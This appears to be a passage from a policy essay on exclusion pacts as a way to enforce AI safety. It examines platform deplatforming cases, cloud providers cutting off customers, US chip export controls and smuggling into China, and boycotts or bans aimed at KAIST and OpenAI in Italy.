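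Google removed Parler from its app store on January 8, and Apple did the same a day later. This stopped new downloads, but people who already had the app could still use it, and anyone could visit the website. Both the app and the website ran on servers rented from Amazon, so the whole network went offline when Amazon ended that service on January 11. Parler sued, alleging that Amazon had conspired with Twitter against a competitor, but a federal judge found hardly any evidence of this and refused to order Amazon to restore the service.

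Parler reopened to existing users on February 15, after five weeks offline, hosted by a small Californian company. Apple had said it would readmit Parler to its app store once Parler moderated posts better, and did so in May 2021, after Parler agreed to hide hate speech from iPhone users. Google readmitted it to its own store in September 2022.

*Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) found that existing users' posts became less toxic after Parler tightened its rules, although users shared more links to questionable sources. Apple and Google therefore seem to have gotten Parler to comply to some extent. They had made stricter moderation a condition of carrying the app, and Parler had no good substitute for their stores. Amazon's refusal to host Parler did more damage at first, but Parler could recover by finding another host.

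### Where Parler's users went

*Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) used data on about 113,000 Americans whose computers or phones the research company Nielsen was tracking. It compared people who had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December 2020 with similar people who had spent that long on other fringe sites, such as Gab and Rumble, but not on Parler. The matched sample contained 996 people.

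They then measured how each group's chance of visiting a site on a given day changed between December and the shutdown. The difference between the two groups' changes is their estimate of the shutdown's effect, in percentage points:

| Sites visited | On computers | On phones |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 | −17.6 |
| Other fringe sites | +10.9 | +15.9 |
| All fringe sites, including Parler | No significant change | No significant change |

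The shutdown stopped Parler for a few weeks but did not reduce its users' demand for similar sites. One weakness is that the comparison group was already using the sites Parler's users moved to. If the newcomers made those sites livelier, the comparison group's habits would have changed too.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest acting against several fringe sites at once. Removing individuals may also work better than removing a whole site. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) found that influencers received less attention online after platforms removed them. Followers can probably replace a website more easily than a particular person.

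Customers of an excluded AI developer would also look for a substitute. The pact would achieve something if they moved to its members, but customers who had chosen the developer for its lax rules would more likely move to another developer with lax rules.

### The forum that outlasted the campaign against it

Members of the forum Kiwi Farms harass people and publish their private details. In August 2022 one of them falsely told Canadian police that a trans activist had committed murders, and the police sent armed officers to her home. She started a Twitter campaign to make Cloudflare drop the forum. Cloudflare, an internet company, protected the forum from attacks that flood a site with traffic until it stops working.

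*No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) studied the campaign against Kiwi Farms using 10.1 million forum posts, about 525,000 messages from the forum's Telegram channels, estimates of web traffic and 11,076 tweets. Cloudflare withdrew its protection on September 3, 2022. A Russian competitor took over but withdrew two days later, and another replacement gave up on September 15. The forum was then offline for about a week. It went down for another week in late October, when several large network operators refused to carry its traffic, and came back on October 30.

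The publicity helped the forum at first, and visits doubled the day after Cloudflare's announcement. But by the end of 2022, posts, active users and visits had all fallen by about half. About 87% of casual users had left, but half of the core members, who had written most of the posts, remained. Newcomers' posts became at least twice as toxic for about two weeks, then settled at the level of older members' posts.

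Vu and colleagues report that the forum's activity at one point returned to its old level, before further disruption pushed the forum mainly onto the dark web, which people can reach only with special software.

Their explanation is that the campaigners lost interest before the forum's owner did. Campaign tweets peaked at nearly 900 a day, fell below 100 within a few weeks and had almost stopped two weeks later. Meanwhile, the owner started his own hosting company, built the forum's own protection against attacks and found other networks to carry its traffic. He had also publicly condemned crimes committed through the forum, which made it harder to prosecute him.

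The companies had also been reluctant to refuse service from the start. Cloudflare initially argued that it should drop customers only under a court order, and that refusing service would only slow the forum down. In May 2023 Harica, a Greek organization that issued the security certificates for the forum's dark-web site, announced that it would revoke them. It postponed the decision a day later, after someone pointed out that only one other organization issued such certificates. Suppliers may therefore be most reluctant to refuse service when the target has few alternatives, which is when a refusal would do the most damage.

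Even so, the joint effort did more than earlier refusals by individual companies. Hundreds of hosting companies banned Kiwi Farms between 2014 and 2019, and Mastercard, Visa and PayPal cut it off in 2016, with no visible effect on its activity.

### Smaller, more toxic or both

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) studied two communities that moved to their own websites after the discussion site Reddit shut them out. One supported Donald Trump, and the other consisted of "incels", men who believe their looks condemn them to live without a partner. The study compared the 120 days before each move with the 120 days after.

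Daily posts fell by 55% in the Trump community and 73% in the incel community from their earlier averages. Only the Trump community became clearly more toxic. Among its posts that mentioned favorite targets, such as Democrats, the toxic share rose by 42%. If the same rise applied to all its posts, the number of toxic posts would still have fallen by about a third (0.45 × 1.42 ≈ 0.64).

The people who moved had been unusually active beforehand, so the community might have looked more toxic only because its casual members had left. To check this, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues followed 8,651 Trump supporters who kept the same username, and found that they had individually become more toxic. But this doesn't necessarily mean their views had become more extreme, because the new site also lacked Reddit's moderation.

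Results differ between platforms. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) found that people banned from Twitter were five times as active on Gettr, an alternative site, as people who used both Twitter and Gettr. Greater use of Gettr was not associated with a substantial rise in toxicity.

The loss of moderation has a parallel in cloud computing. A cloud company could require AI developers to test their models as a condition of service. If it then dropped a developer that tested too little, the requirement would no longer apply to that developer, and its next host might not require any tests.

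### Microsoft and the Israeli army's data

On August 6, 2025, the *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. On September 25, Microsoft's president announced that the company had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services (Smith 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). Microsoft made this decision alone and continued its other work for the Israeli military.

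By then the unit had moved as much as 8,000 terabytes of data out of Microsoft's Dutch data center, within days of the *Guardian*'s report, and planned to transfer it to Amazon, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. Lawfare reports that military officials told Israeli media the unit had backed up the data before losing access. An Israeli security official told the Associated Press that the decision did "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the army, according to SecurityWeek, though officials would have reason to say this even if it were untrue.

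In November 2026 a further *Guardian* investigation found that Israeli intelligence was allegedly uploading photographs, videos and confidential information to Amazon's cloud, according to the Greek news site Skai.gr (2026). The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reports that the cutoff is complicating an American prosecution that relies on Israeli recordings.

Israel had prepared for such a refusal years earlier. In 2021 it signed a $1.2 billion cloud contract with Google and Amazon. Leaked documents described by The Wire show that the contract forbids the companies to restrict Israel's use of their services, even if it breaks their usual terms. They reportedly won the contract over Microsoft partly because they were willing to accept such conditions. Google says its acceptable-use policy applies. An AI developer with several cloud companies bidding for its business could ask for the same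 protection, and a company that insisted on keeping the right to refuse service might lose the sale.

Microsoft also had trouble finding out what its customer was doing. To protect customers' privacy, it relied on its own business records and did not look at the stored data. Smith acknowledged that the *Guardian* had sources with information Microsoft couldn't access. Similarly, a cloud company could know that a developer was using 100,000 chips but not what it was training or whether anyone had tested the result. The customer checks proposed by Egan and Heim would identify large users but wouldn't by themselves show either of these things.

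### Why a cluster is harder to replace than a web host

Websites and stored data can move to a new host because many companies sell similar servers. Moving 8,000 terabytes over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection would take about a week. By contrast, training a frontier model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips that exchange results constantly, so a developer can't easily piece together a replacement from small providers. Even SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, had trouble keeping a cluster synchronized because of mixed generations of chips and an aging network, according to Rallies' *SpaceX Leases Memphis Data Center to Anthropic, Secures Google AI Contracts*.

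Building a new cluster is slow too. In 2024 xAI took 122 days to build the first phase of its Colossus data center, with about 100,000 chips, which was exceptionally fast. A developer would also need to secure the chips and electricity beforehand. Five weeks offline hurt Parler, and an excluded developer that had to build its own cluster would probably wait many months.

Renting can be much quicker if somebody has a spare cluster. In May 2026 Anthropic was short of compute because usage had grown far faster than planned. It agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 chips, and expected access within the month, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity*. The delay an exclusion would cause a developer therefore depends mostly on whether anyone outside the pact has a large idle cluster.

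The effect of a refusal also depends on how many suppliers join it. Suppose a developer rents equal amounts of compute from four companies and plans a 90-day training run. If the run's speed depends only on the amount of compute, it takes 120 days when one company refuses, 180 when two do and 360 when three do. The third refusal adds six months to the run, compared with one month for the first. The last supplier could therefore charge a great deal to stay, as the merchants who remained in Bruges could.

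Cloud companies that want to contain a dangerous model would have to refuse service before training ends, because a finished model is small enough to move quickly. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which the same connection could move in under three minutes. The developer still needs chips to serve the model to customers, but can divide that work among many smaller data centers.

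### Developers that rent from their rivals

Google, Meta and SpaceX own large data centers, so a refusal by cloud companies would do little to stop them from training. A refusal by chipmakers would affect them more. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their compute, often from competitors. OpenAI began using Google's cloud in 2025, and Anthropic's suppliers include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX.

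SpaceX's deal with Anthropic shows how easily business can override hostility. Three months earlier, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, was calling Anthropic "evil", according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). But SpaceX had more compute than its own chatbot, Grok, could use. Anthropic is to pay SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month for compute until May 2029, according to Chowdhry's *Anthropic*. That is about $15 billion a year, while an estimate in Fortune (2026) put Grok's annual revenue below $1 billion. A supplier in that position would lose far more by joining a pact against its customer than it could hope to gain by selling its own chatbot to that customer's users.

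Either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice. This helps a safety pact because SpaceX could leave without breaking the contract, but weakens it because Anthropic would have three months to look for another supplier. Unit 8200 needed only days, though it was moving data rather than replacing chips.

Musk has also said that SpaceX may take the compute back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, points out that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm. Anthropic can't know in advance how to comply, and other cloud companies would have no particular reason to accept Musk's judgment. A developer could more easily meet a requirement to let a named outside auditor test each model before release, and several suppliers could put the same clause in their contracts.

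## Chip export controls against China

Since October 2022, the United States has been trying to keep AI chips out of China altogether, which goes further than a cloud company's refusal to rent them out. This is the largest exclusion yet attempted in AI. The United States persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to take part, so the controls are an exclusion pact as well as American law.

### What China can't freely buy

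The controls cover the most advanced AI chips, most of which Nvidia designs in California and TSMC makes in Taiwan. They also cover high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that feed data to an AI chip and comes mainly from South Korea. The United States and its allies restrict exports of chipmaking machines as well, to stop China from making good substitutes.

The United States needed other countries' help to keep chipmaking machines out of China. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and Japan's Tokyo Electron makes other essential equipment. If American toolmakers alone had stopped selling to China, foreign competitors could have replaced them. The Dutch government had kept ASML's best machines out of China since 2019, at American urging. In January 2023, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict some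 less advanced equipment as well.

The American rules have changed often, and not always in the same direction:

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines | Tighter |
| 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands restrict machines, and the United States bans the slower chips Nvidia had designed for China | Tighter |
| December 2024 | The United States adds high-bandwidth memory | Tighter |
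| January–May 2025 | The Biden administration announces caps on chip sales to most countries, and the Trump administration drops them | No lasting change |
| April–August 2025 | The United States stops sales of the H20, Nvidia's next chip for China, then allows them for 15% of the revenue | Tighter, then looser |
| December 2025–January 2026 | The United States allows the stronger H200, case by case, for a 25% share | Looser |
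| November 2026 | The Commerce Department proposes to require licenses for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil | Tighter |

Congress may soon tighten the export controls further. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), congressional leaders agreed in December to attach three bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines and give allies 150 days to align their rules.

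### An exclusion with no way back in

The United States imposed the controls for strategic advantage. A month before they began, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the country had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) describes the worldwide caps of January 2025 as an attempt to preserve the American lead in AI, and CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* says their purpose was to ensure that China "never reaches escape velocity in the AI race".

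No safety commitment by China would therefore have ended the controls. The United States has relaxed them in return for other things, such as a share of Nvidia's revenue. In November 2025, as part of a truce, it also suspended a rule that had extended export restrictions on blacklisted companies to their subsidiaries. In return, China suspended new limits on exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need. So the controls can show how well an exclusion contains a large country, but not whether China would have accepted AI safety rules in exchange for chips.

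### How large the compute gap is

Researchers usually compare AI computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (first sold in 2022) that could do the same number of calculations per second. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applies this measure to one of China's largest AI data centers, a site in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. Cottier and Bye work for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth.

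Cottier and Bye used satellite images to count the cooling units on the buildings, which indicate how much electricity the computers inside can use. They then used Huawei's sales over time to work out which chips the buildings probably contain. They estimated about 113,000 chips, with the computing power of 81,000 H100s, or 7% of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The margin of error runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2.

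The national figures are similar to those for a single site, which could mislead if China spreads its chips over more places. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute shipped since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself.

China seems to lack chips rather than buildings or electricity. It has over 24 gigawatts of capacity in data centers of all kinds, and the United States has 56, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). China therefore has more than two-fifths of the American data center capacity, but about a seventh of the American AI compute.

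The controls probably don't explain the whole gap. Epoch AI also estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, so they might have bought far fewer chips than their American competitors even without the controls. But Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip ban, not money.

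Huawei can't make up the shortage soon. Epoch AI estimates that it will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s, about 26 times as much. Memory is Huawei's main bottleneck. About a third of its 2026 chips depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and half use a slower kind of memory. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory after its stockpile ran out, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

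After that, the weakness of Huawei's individual chips will matter more. Without ASML's best machines, Huawei's manufacturer can fit only about half as many transistors in a given area as TSMC can, and Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own equivalents until after 2030. China could therefore become more dependent on foreign chips for a few years, at least relative to its competitors, even as its own production grows.

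### How little the models trail

China's best AI models are much closer to America's than its share of compute would suggest. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. According to the web page *US vs China*, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the top models from the two countries 2.7 percentage points apart, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. A small gap on a test can hide a larger one in difficult work, since two strong models may both answer nearly every question correctly.

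A large compute gap might produce only a short delay because researchers keep finding ways to train a given model with less compute, and Chinese developers can read most published research and learn from American models' answers. The shortage may also matter more for running models than for training them, because a developer needs more chips as it gains customers. Chinese executives still feel the shortage, and *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (eWeek, January 2026) reported that some of them were publicly lowering expectations.

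Chinese developers are also using more domestic chips. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's newest chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Training a model on these chips is harder than running one, but Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips are also beginning to be used to train models. Meituan, another Chinese developer, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips.

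The Chinese developer Z.ai, which the United States has blacklisted, has reportedly finished a one-gigawatt data center that uses only Chinese chips and switched part of it on (James, 2026, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*). When full, the site would have several times Horinger's power. But Cottier and Bye searched widely for large Chinese sites and found only two others likely to match Horinger, so much of Z.ai's site may still be empty.

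American companies now use Chinese AI. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported in November 2026 that companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap and easy to customize. The chairs want to bar these models from federal contract work. But anyone can download the weights, so a company can run a Chinese model on American chips without the developer supplying any compute.

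Publishing weights suits a developer that is short of chips, and Hugging Face links the recent boom in open models to the changing supply of chips. If the export controls encouraged developers to publish weights, they harmed safety, since nobody can recall published weights if a model turns out to be dangerous. But Meta also published its models' weights for years without facing such controls, so Chinese developers might well have done the same without them.

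### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China, or roughly a third of the country's AI compute. That is about eight times the compute Huawei has at Horinger.

This figure combines two estimates. The first, 530,000, starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say left the legal supply chain, equal to almost 300,000 H100s, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second, 700,000, multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by how much each sells. The two are fairly close given how little data there is for either method, but the true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

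Two companies account for most of the alleged cases. US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000. On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He said Nvidia had not knowingly diverted any chips and had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled any (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). The Justice Department is investigating.

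Trade records also suggest that buyers are evading the controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Some buyers barely hide their purchases. C4ADS (2026), a research group in Washington, found Chinese universities and research institutes buying restricted Nvidia chips as part of larger contracts.

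Smuggling is hard to stop because it is profitable. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the maker's price, according to Epoch AI. Suppose a broker buys $100 million worth of servers and resells them in China for $150 million. Epoch AI's middle guess is that 25% of smuggling is detected. If the broker has a 25% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $150 million for the deal to lose money on average. Epoch AI's figure includes cases that only journalists have exposed, so the chance of punishment is presumably lower and the necessary penalty higher.

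Chinese companies can also rent advanced chips in other countries, which American rules generally allowed as of April 2026. Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much they rent. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, customers could use as many chips remotely as they wanted, even chips too advanced to export to China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs something like a know-your-customer rule, as Egan and Heim proposed in 2023.

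The November 2026 proposal is intended to close this gap by controlling where the chips go. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), quoting the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that it is meant to keep Chinese customers from remotely using data centers in the five countries. The OVERWATCH Act also addresses remote access. Either measure would burden countries that have done nothing to provoke the United States, and could give them a reason to look for another supplier.

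For now, that supplier is unlikely to be Huawei. In September 2026 it shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because it couldn't meet demand in China (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). While this shortage lasts, if a coalition cut off a third country's chips, China would replace few of them.

### Whether the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking

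The controls give Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, but they also deprive the chipmakers of the machines and memory they need to serve those customers.

Demand has grown. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make nearly twice as many AI chips in 2026 as in 2025, and China's largest memory maker is increasing its output of high-bandwidth memory. But China began subsidizing its chip industry long before 2022. It set up a large national investment fund in 2014, and Huawei released its first Ascend AI chips in 2018 and 2019. The worldwide AI boom would also have increased demand for chips whatever the trade rules.

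The Chinese government has added exclusions of its own. After the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's Ascend and Kunpeng progress* says the government increasingly requires domestic buyers to use local chips. These measures may partly be a response to the controls, since China has reason to worry about being cut off again. They also protect an industry that China wanted anyway.

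The controls have probably made China try harder to produce its own chips but also made it less able to do so. For the most advanced chips, the loss of ability has mattered more so far. Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, so extra demand does little to raise its output until it gets better chipmaking machines and more memory. Over ten or fifteen years, the extra effort could matter more, especially if China learns to make the machines itself.

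### China's stance on AI safety

Concern about AI risks grew in China's policy documents while the export controls were in place, which suggests that exclusion did not harden China against AI safety. In an April 2025 speech, Xi Jinping called for both self-reliance in advanced chips and early warning of new AI risks. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, published that July, called for international cooperation on safety, and a government-backed safety framework in September discussed the danger of AI escaping human control.

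In November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for an AI system's whole life cycle, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. The same month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival.

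China has also kept talking to the United States. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to start a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

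This doesn't show that the controls made China more cautious. AI became far more powerful during these years, which would worry any government. Neither side has connected these safety statements to chips, and a government that is behind in a race might endorse limits on AI hoping to slow the leader. Official documents are also a poor guide to what Chinese developers do. At most, the record shows that the controls didn't prevent China from taking an interest in safety or agreeing to talks.

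The export controls became a grievance in talks between the US and China on AI. At the first meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese side objected to American restrictions. When the three chip measures entered the defense bill in July 2026, Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China might have agreed to something more specific without the controls.

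### Members that would rather sell

For the pact's members, refusing China means giving up sales. After the 2022 rules, Nvidia designed slower chips that stayed just within the limits, and it did so again after the government banned those. DeepSeek used slower chips of this kind to train the model that made it famous. Selling them was legal, so it wasn't defection, but it weakened the pact as defection would.

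In 2025, Nvidia also lobbied successfully, with White House support, against the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. Senator Jim Banks, who championed that bill and now champions OVERWATCH, told Huang at the December hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting it. According to Faisal, Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 to China and tells investors to expect no revenue there, though it still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in its latest quarter. Nvidia has also said it will require some foreign cloud companies to install software that can track its chips.

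The allies have been reluctant for similar reasons. China bought more than a third of what ASML sold in 2024, partly because Chinese companies were stocking up before the rules got stricter. ASML expects the share to be about 20% in 2026. An early version of the MATCH Act would have banned companies like ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators settled for requiring them to ask for American permission. The 150-day deadline puts pressure on governments that joined voluntarily and have moved more slowly than the United States wanted.

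The American government has been the coalition's least consistent member, and some of the largest potential leaks have involved legal exports rather than smuggling. In 2025 it allowed H20 exports to China, banned them and allowed them again within about four months. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so those exports would have provided more than three times the computing power of Huawei's entire output that year.

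### AI labs that refuse Chinese customers

American developers have gone further than the law requires. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving any company that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from China or other countries where it doesn't offer its models. This cut off Chinese companies that had been getting access through foreign subsidiaries. Anthropic has said the decision cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue.

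Anthropic acted alone in refusing to sell access to Chinese-owned companies. OpenAI had blocked access to its models from China in 2024, but there is no known agreement among the labs to refuse these customers. Anthropic's rule is also based on ownership rather than conduct, so it excludes a Chinese-owned company with excellent safety practices but allows a careless American-owned one.

The labs' cooperation against the copying of their models is closer to a pact. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. When a lab closes such accounts, the copier can open new ones or turn to a competitor's model, so it helps if labs warn each other, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began doing that April.

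It isn't clear how well these warnings work. The copiers had already got around a ban on access from China, and a warning helps only if new fake accounts resemble the old ones. Copying also weakens the chip controls, because a developer that trains on a stronger model's answers can reach the same level with less compute.

### The argument over tighter controls

Anthropic wants stricter chip controls. In an April 2025 submission to the US government, it argued that America's lead in AI depends on its lead in compute, that Chinese chipmakers still have serious production problems, and that delaying the worldwide caps would give China time to smuggle chips through other countries. Amodei has also argued that a lead over China gives democracies some time to develop AI more carefully.

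The argument works only if the leaders spend the time that way. Suppose an American lab is nine months ahead of its closest Chinese competitor but only three months ahead of its closest American one. It could add six months of testing and stay ahead of the Chinese competitor, but it would fall behind the American one after three months. The lead over China therefore helps most if something such as a law slows all the American developers together. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers and would gain commercially from their exclusion, although its decision to give up Chinese-owned customers is evidence that money isn't its only motive.

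Opponents of the controls often begin with the harm to American business. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, argues against adding the chip bills to the defense bill because they would hurt the American AI chip industry. Huang has long argued that it's better for Chinese developers to depend on American technology, because otherwise they will build their own and eventually sell it to everyone else. Huang's argument is weaker while Huawei can't meet even Chinese demand, but it could become much stronger in the 2030s.

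The best argument against the controls is that they make a safety agreement with China harder to reach. They have delayed Chinese models by perhaps some months, but they have also given China a lasting reason to distrust American proposals and to hide how much compute it has. Smuggled chips are also harder to monitor than legal ones. Any agreement to limit dangerous training would require both countries to account for their chips, and China would have to reveal hundreds of thousands that it was never supposed to have.

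The controls also use up some of the United States' bargaining leverage. When it allowed H200 sales at the end of 2025, it asked for a quarter of the revenue, but it could have asked instead for outside testing of any model trained on the chips. China might well have refused, as it refused many of the H20s, but there is no public sign that anyone made the offer.

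## Boycotts and bans aimed at AI developers: KAIST, ChatGPT in Italy, Grok and NeurIPS

The United States never offered to lift its chip controls if China met a safety condition. Researchers and regulators have made clearer demands in several smaller boycotts and bans aimed at AI developers, and most of the targets responded within weeks. Some of these were legal bans by a single government rather than exclusion pacts, but they still show what a developer will change to regain what it lost.

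### A promise from KAIST

In February 2018 KAIST, South Korea's leading research university, opened a center for military AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'* (Park, 2018) lists the center's four main tasks as a command system, navigation for an unmanned submarine, aviation training and object tracking.

More than 50 AI researchers from around the world, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, agreed to boycott all of KAIST. Walsh, Williams and colleagues (2018), in *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST*, said they would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or contribute to any research project involving it until the president gave assurances that the center would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". This was a full exclusion pact, with named members and a stated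 condition.

The researchers planned to release the letter on April 4. KAIST replied within hours that it had "no intention" of developing such weapons, according to the Taipei Times (2018). Toby Walsh, who organized the boycott, had asked for this assurance earlier without getting it, and at first said the reply left some questions open. *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (Times Higher Education, 2018) reported that he called off the boycott on April 9 after consulting the other signatories.

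KAIST may have changed only its public statements, though this looks like very fast compliance. It denied ever having planned such weapons and said it would continue its defense research and its work with Hanwha Systems. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), which lists the boycott among AI researchers' recent political actions, says that KAIST "clarified" its position, and that description is probably accurate.

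The promise was also hard to check because the letter contained no definition of "meaningful human control" and no demand for inspections. If an unmanned submarine found its own targets and an officer on shore had ten seconds to veto each attack, KAIST could say the officer was in control, and Walsh could say ten seconds was too short for that control to be meaningful.

KAIST set up an ethics subcommittee on AI, according to Jun's *KAIST launches ethics subcommittee on AI* (2018), and that June it hosted Walsh at a public forum on AI ethics. Its military work also continued. KAIST's *History of Institute for Security Convergence* lists agreements with the army, the navy and several arms companies between 2017 and 2021. In 2020 KAIST and Hanwha Systems joined a $15.6 million program to make unmanned naval vessels operate as a group. Kim (2020) reports that the program would use AI for "situational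 awareness and mission engagement". In 2023 Hanwha Aerospace, another Hanwha group company, opened a center at KAIST for self-driving military vehicles, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Aero Partners with KAIST to Develop Autonomous Driving Technology*.

None of this proves that KAIST broke its promise, because a vehicle can drive itself while a person decides whether to fire. But there is no public sign that the signatories or anyone else outside KAIST ever checked.

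The roboticist Ronald Arkin thought it "a bit extreme" to boycott an entire university over one laboratory, according to Crowder (2018). A narrower boycott would have been fairer to KAIST's other researchers, but it would have been a weak threat because people who oppose autonomous weapons were unlikely to work with the weapons center anyway.

### Italy's list for OpenAI

On March 20, 2023, a data breach at OpenAI exposed some ChatGPT users' conversations and payment details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the company to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. The two sides met by video on April 5. On April 11 the Garante issued nine demands, which it set out in Garante privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet seven of them before ChatGPT could return. Together, these seven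 required it to:

- publish a notice explaining how it used people's data to train its models, and show it to Italian users before they signed up or logged back in
- let people object to the use of their data for training, whether or not they used ChatGPT, and ask for false statements about them to be corrected or erased
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead
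- ask Italian users their age, and turn away those who said they were minors.

The other two demands had later deadlines. OpenAI was to run an information campaign in the Italian media by May 15, and to send the Garante a plan by May 31 for verifying users' ages instead of relying on the ages they state.

ChatGPT returned on April 28, about four weeks after the ban, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. A precise list of requirements had made it easy for OpenAI to see what it had to do and for the Garante to check whether it had done it.

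The Garante had less success with its later demands. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, alleging among other things that the company had never run the required campaign and had no adequate system for checking ages. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the fine in March 2026. It held that the case should have passed to the Irish regulator once OpenAI had an establishment in Ireland, so the ruling did not depend on whether OpenAI had broken the rules.

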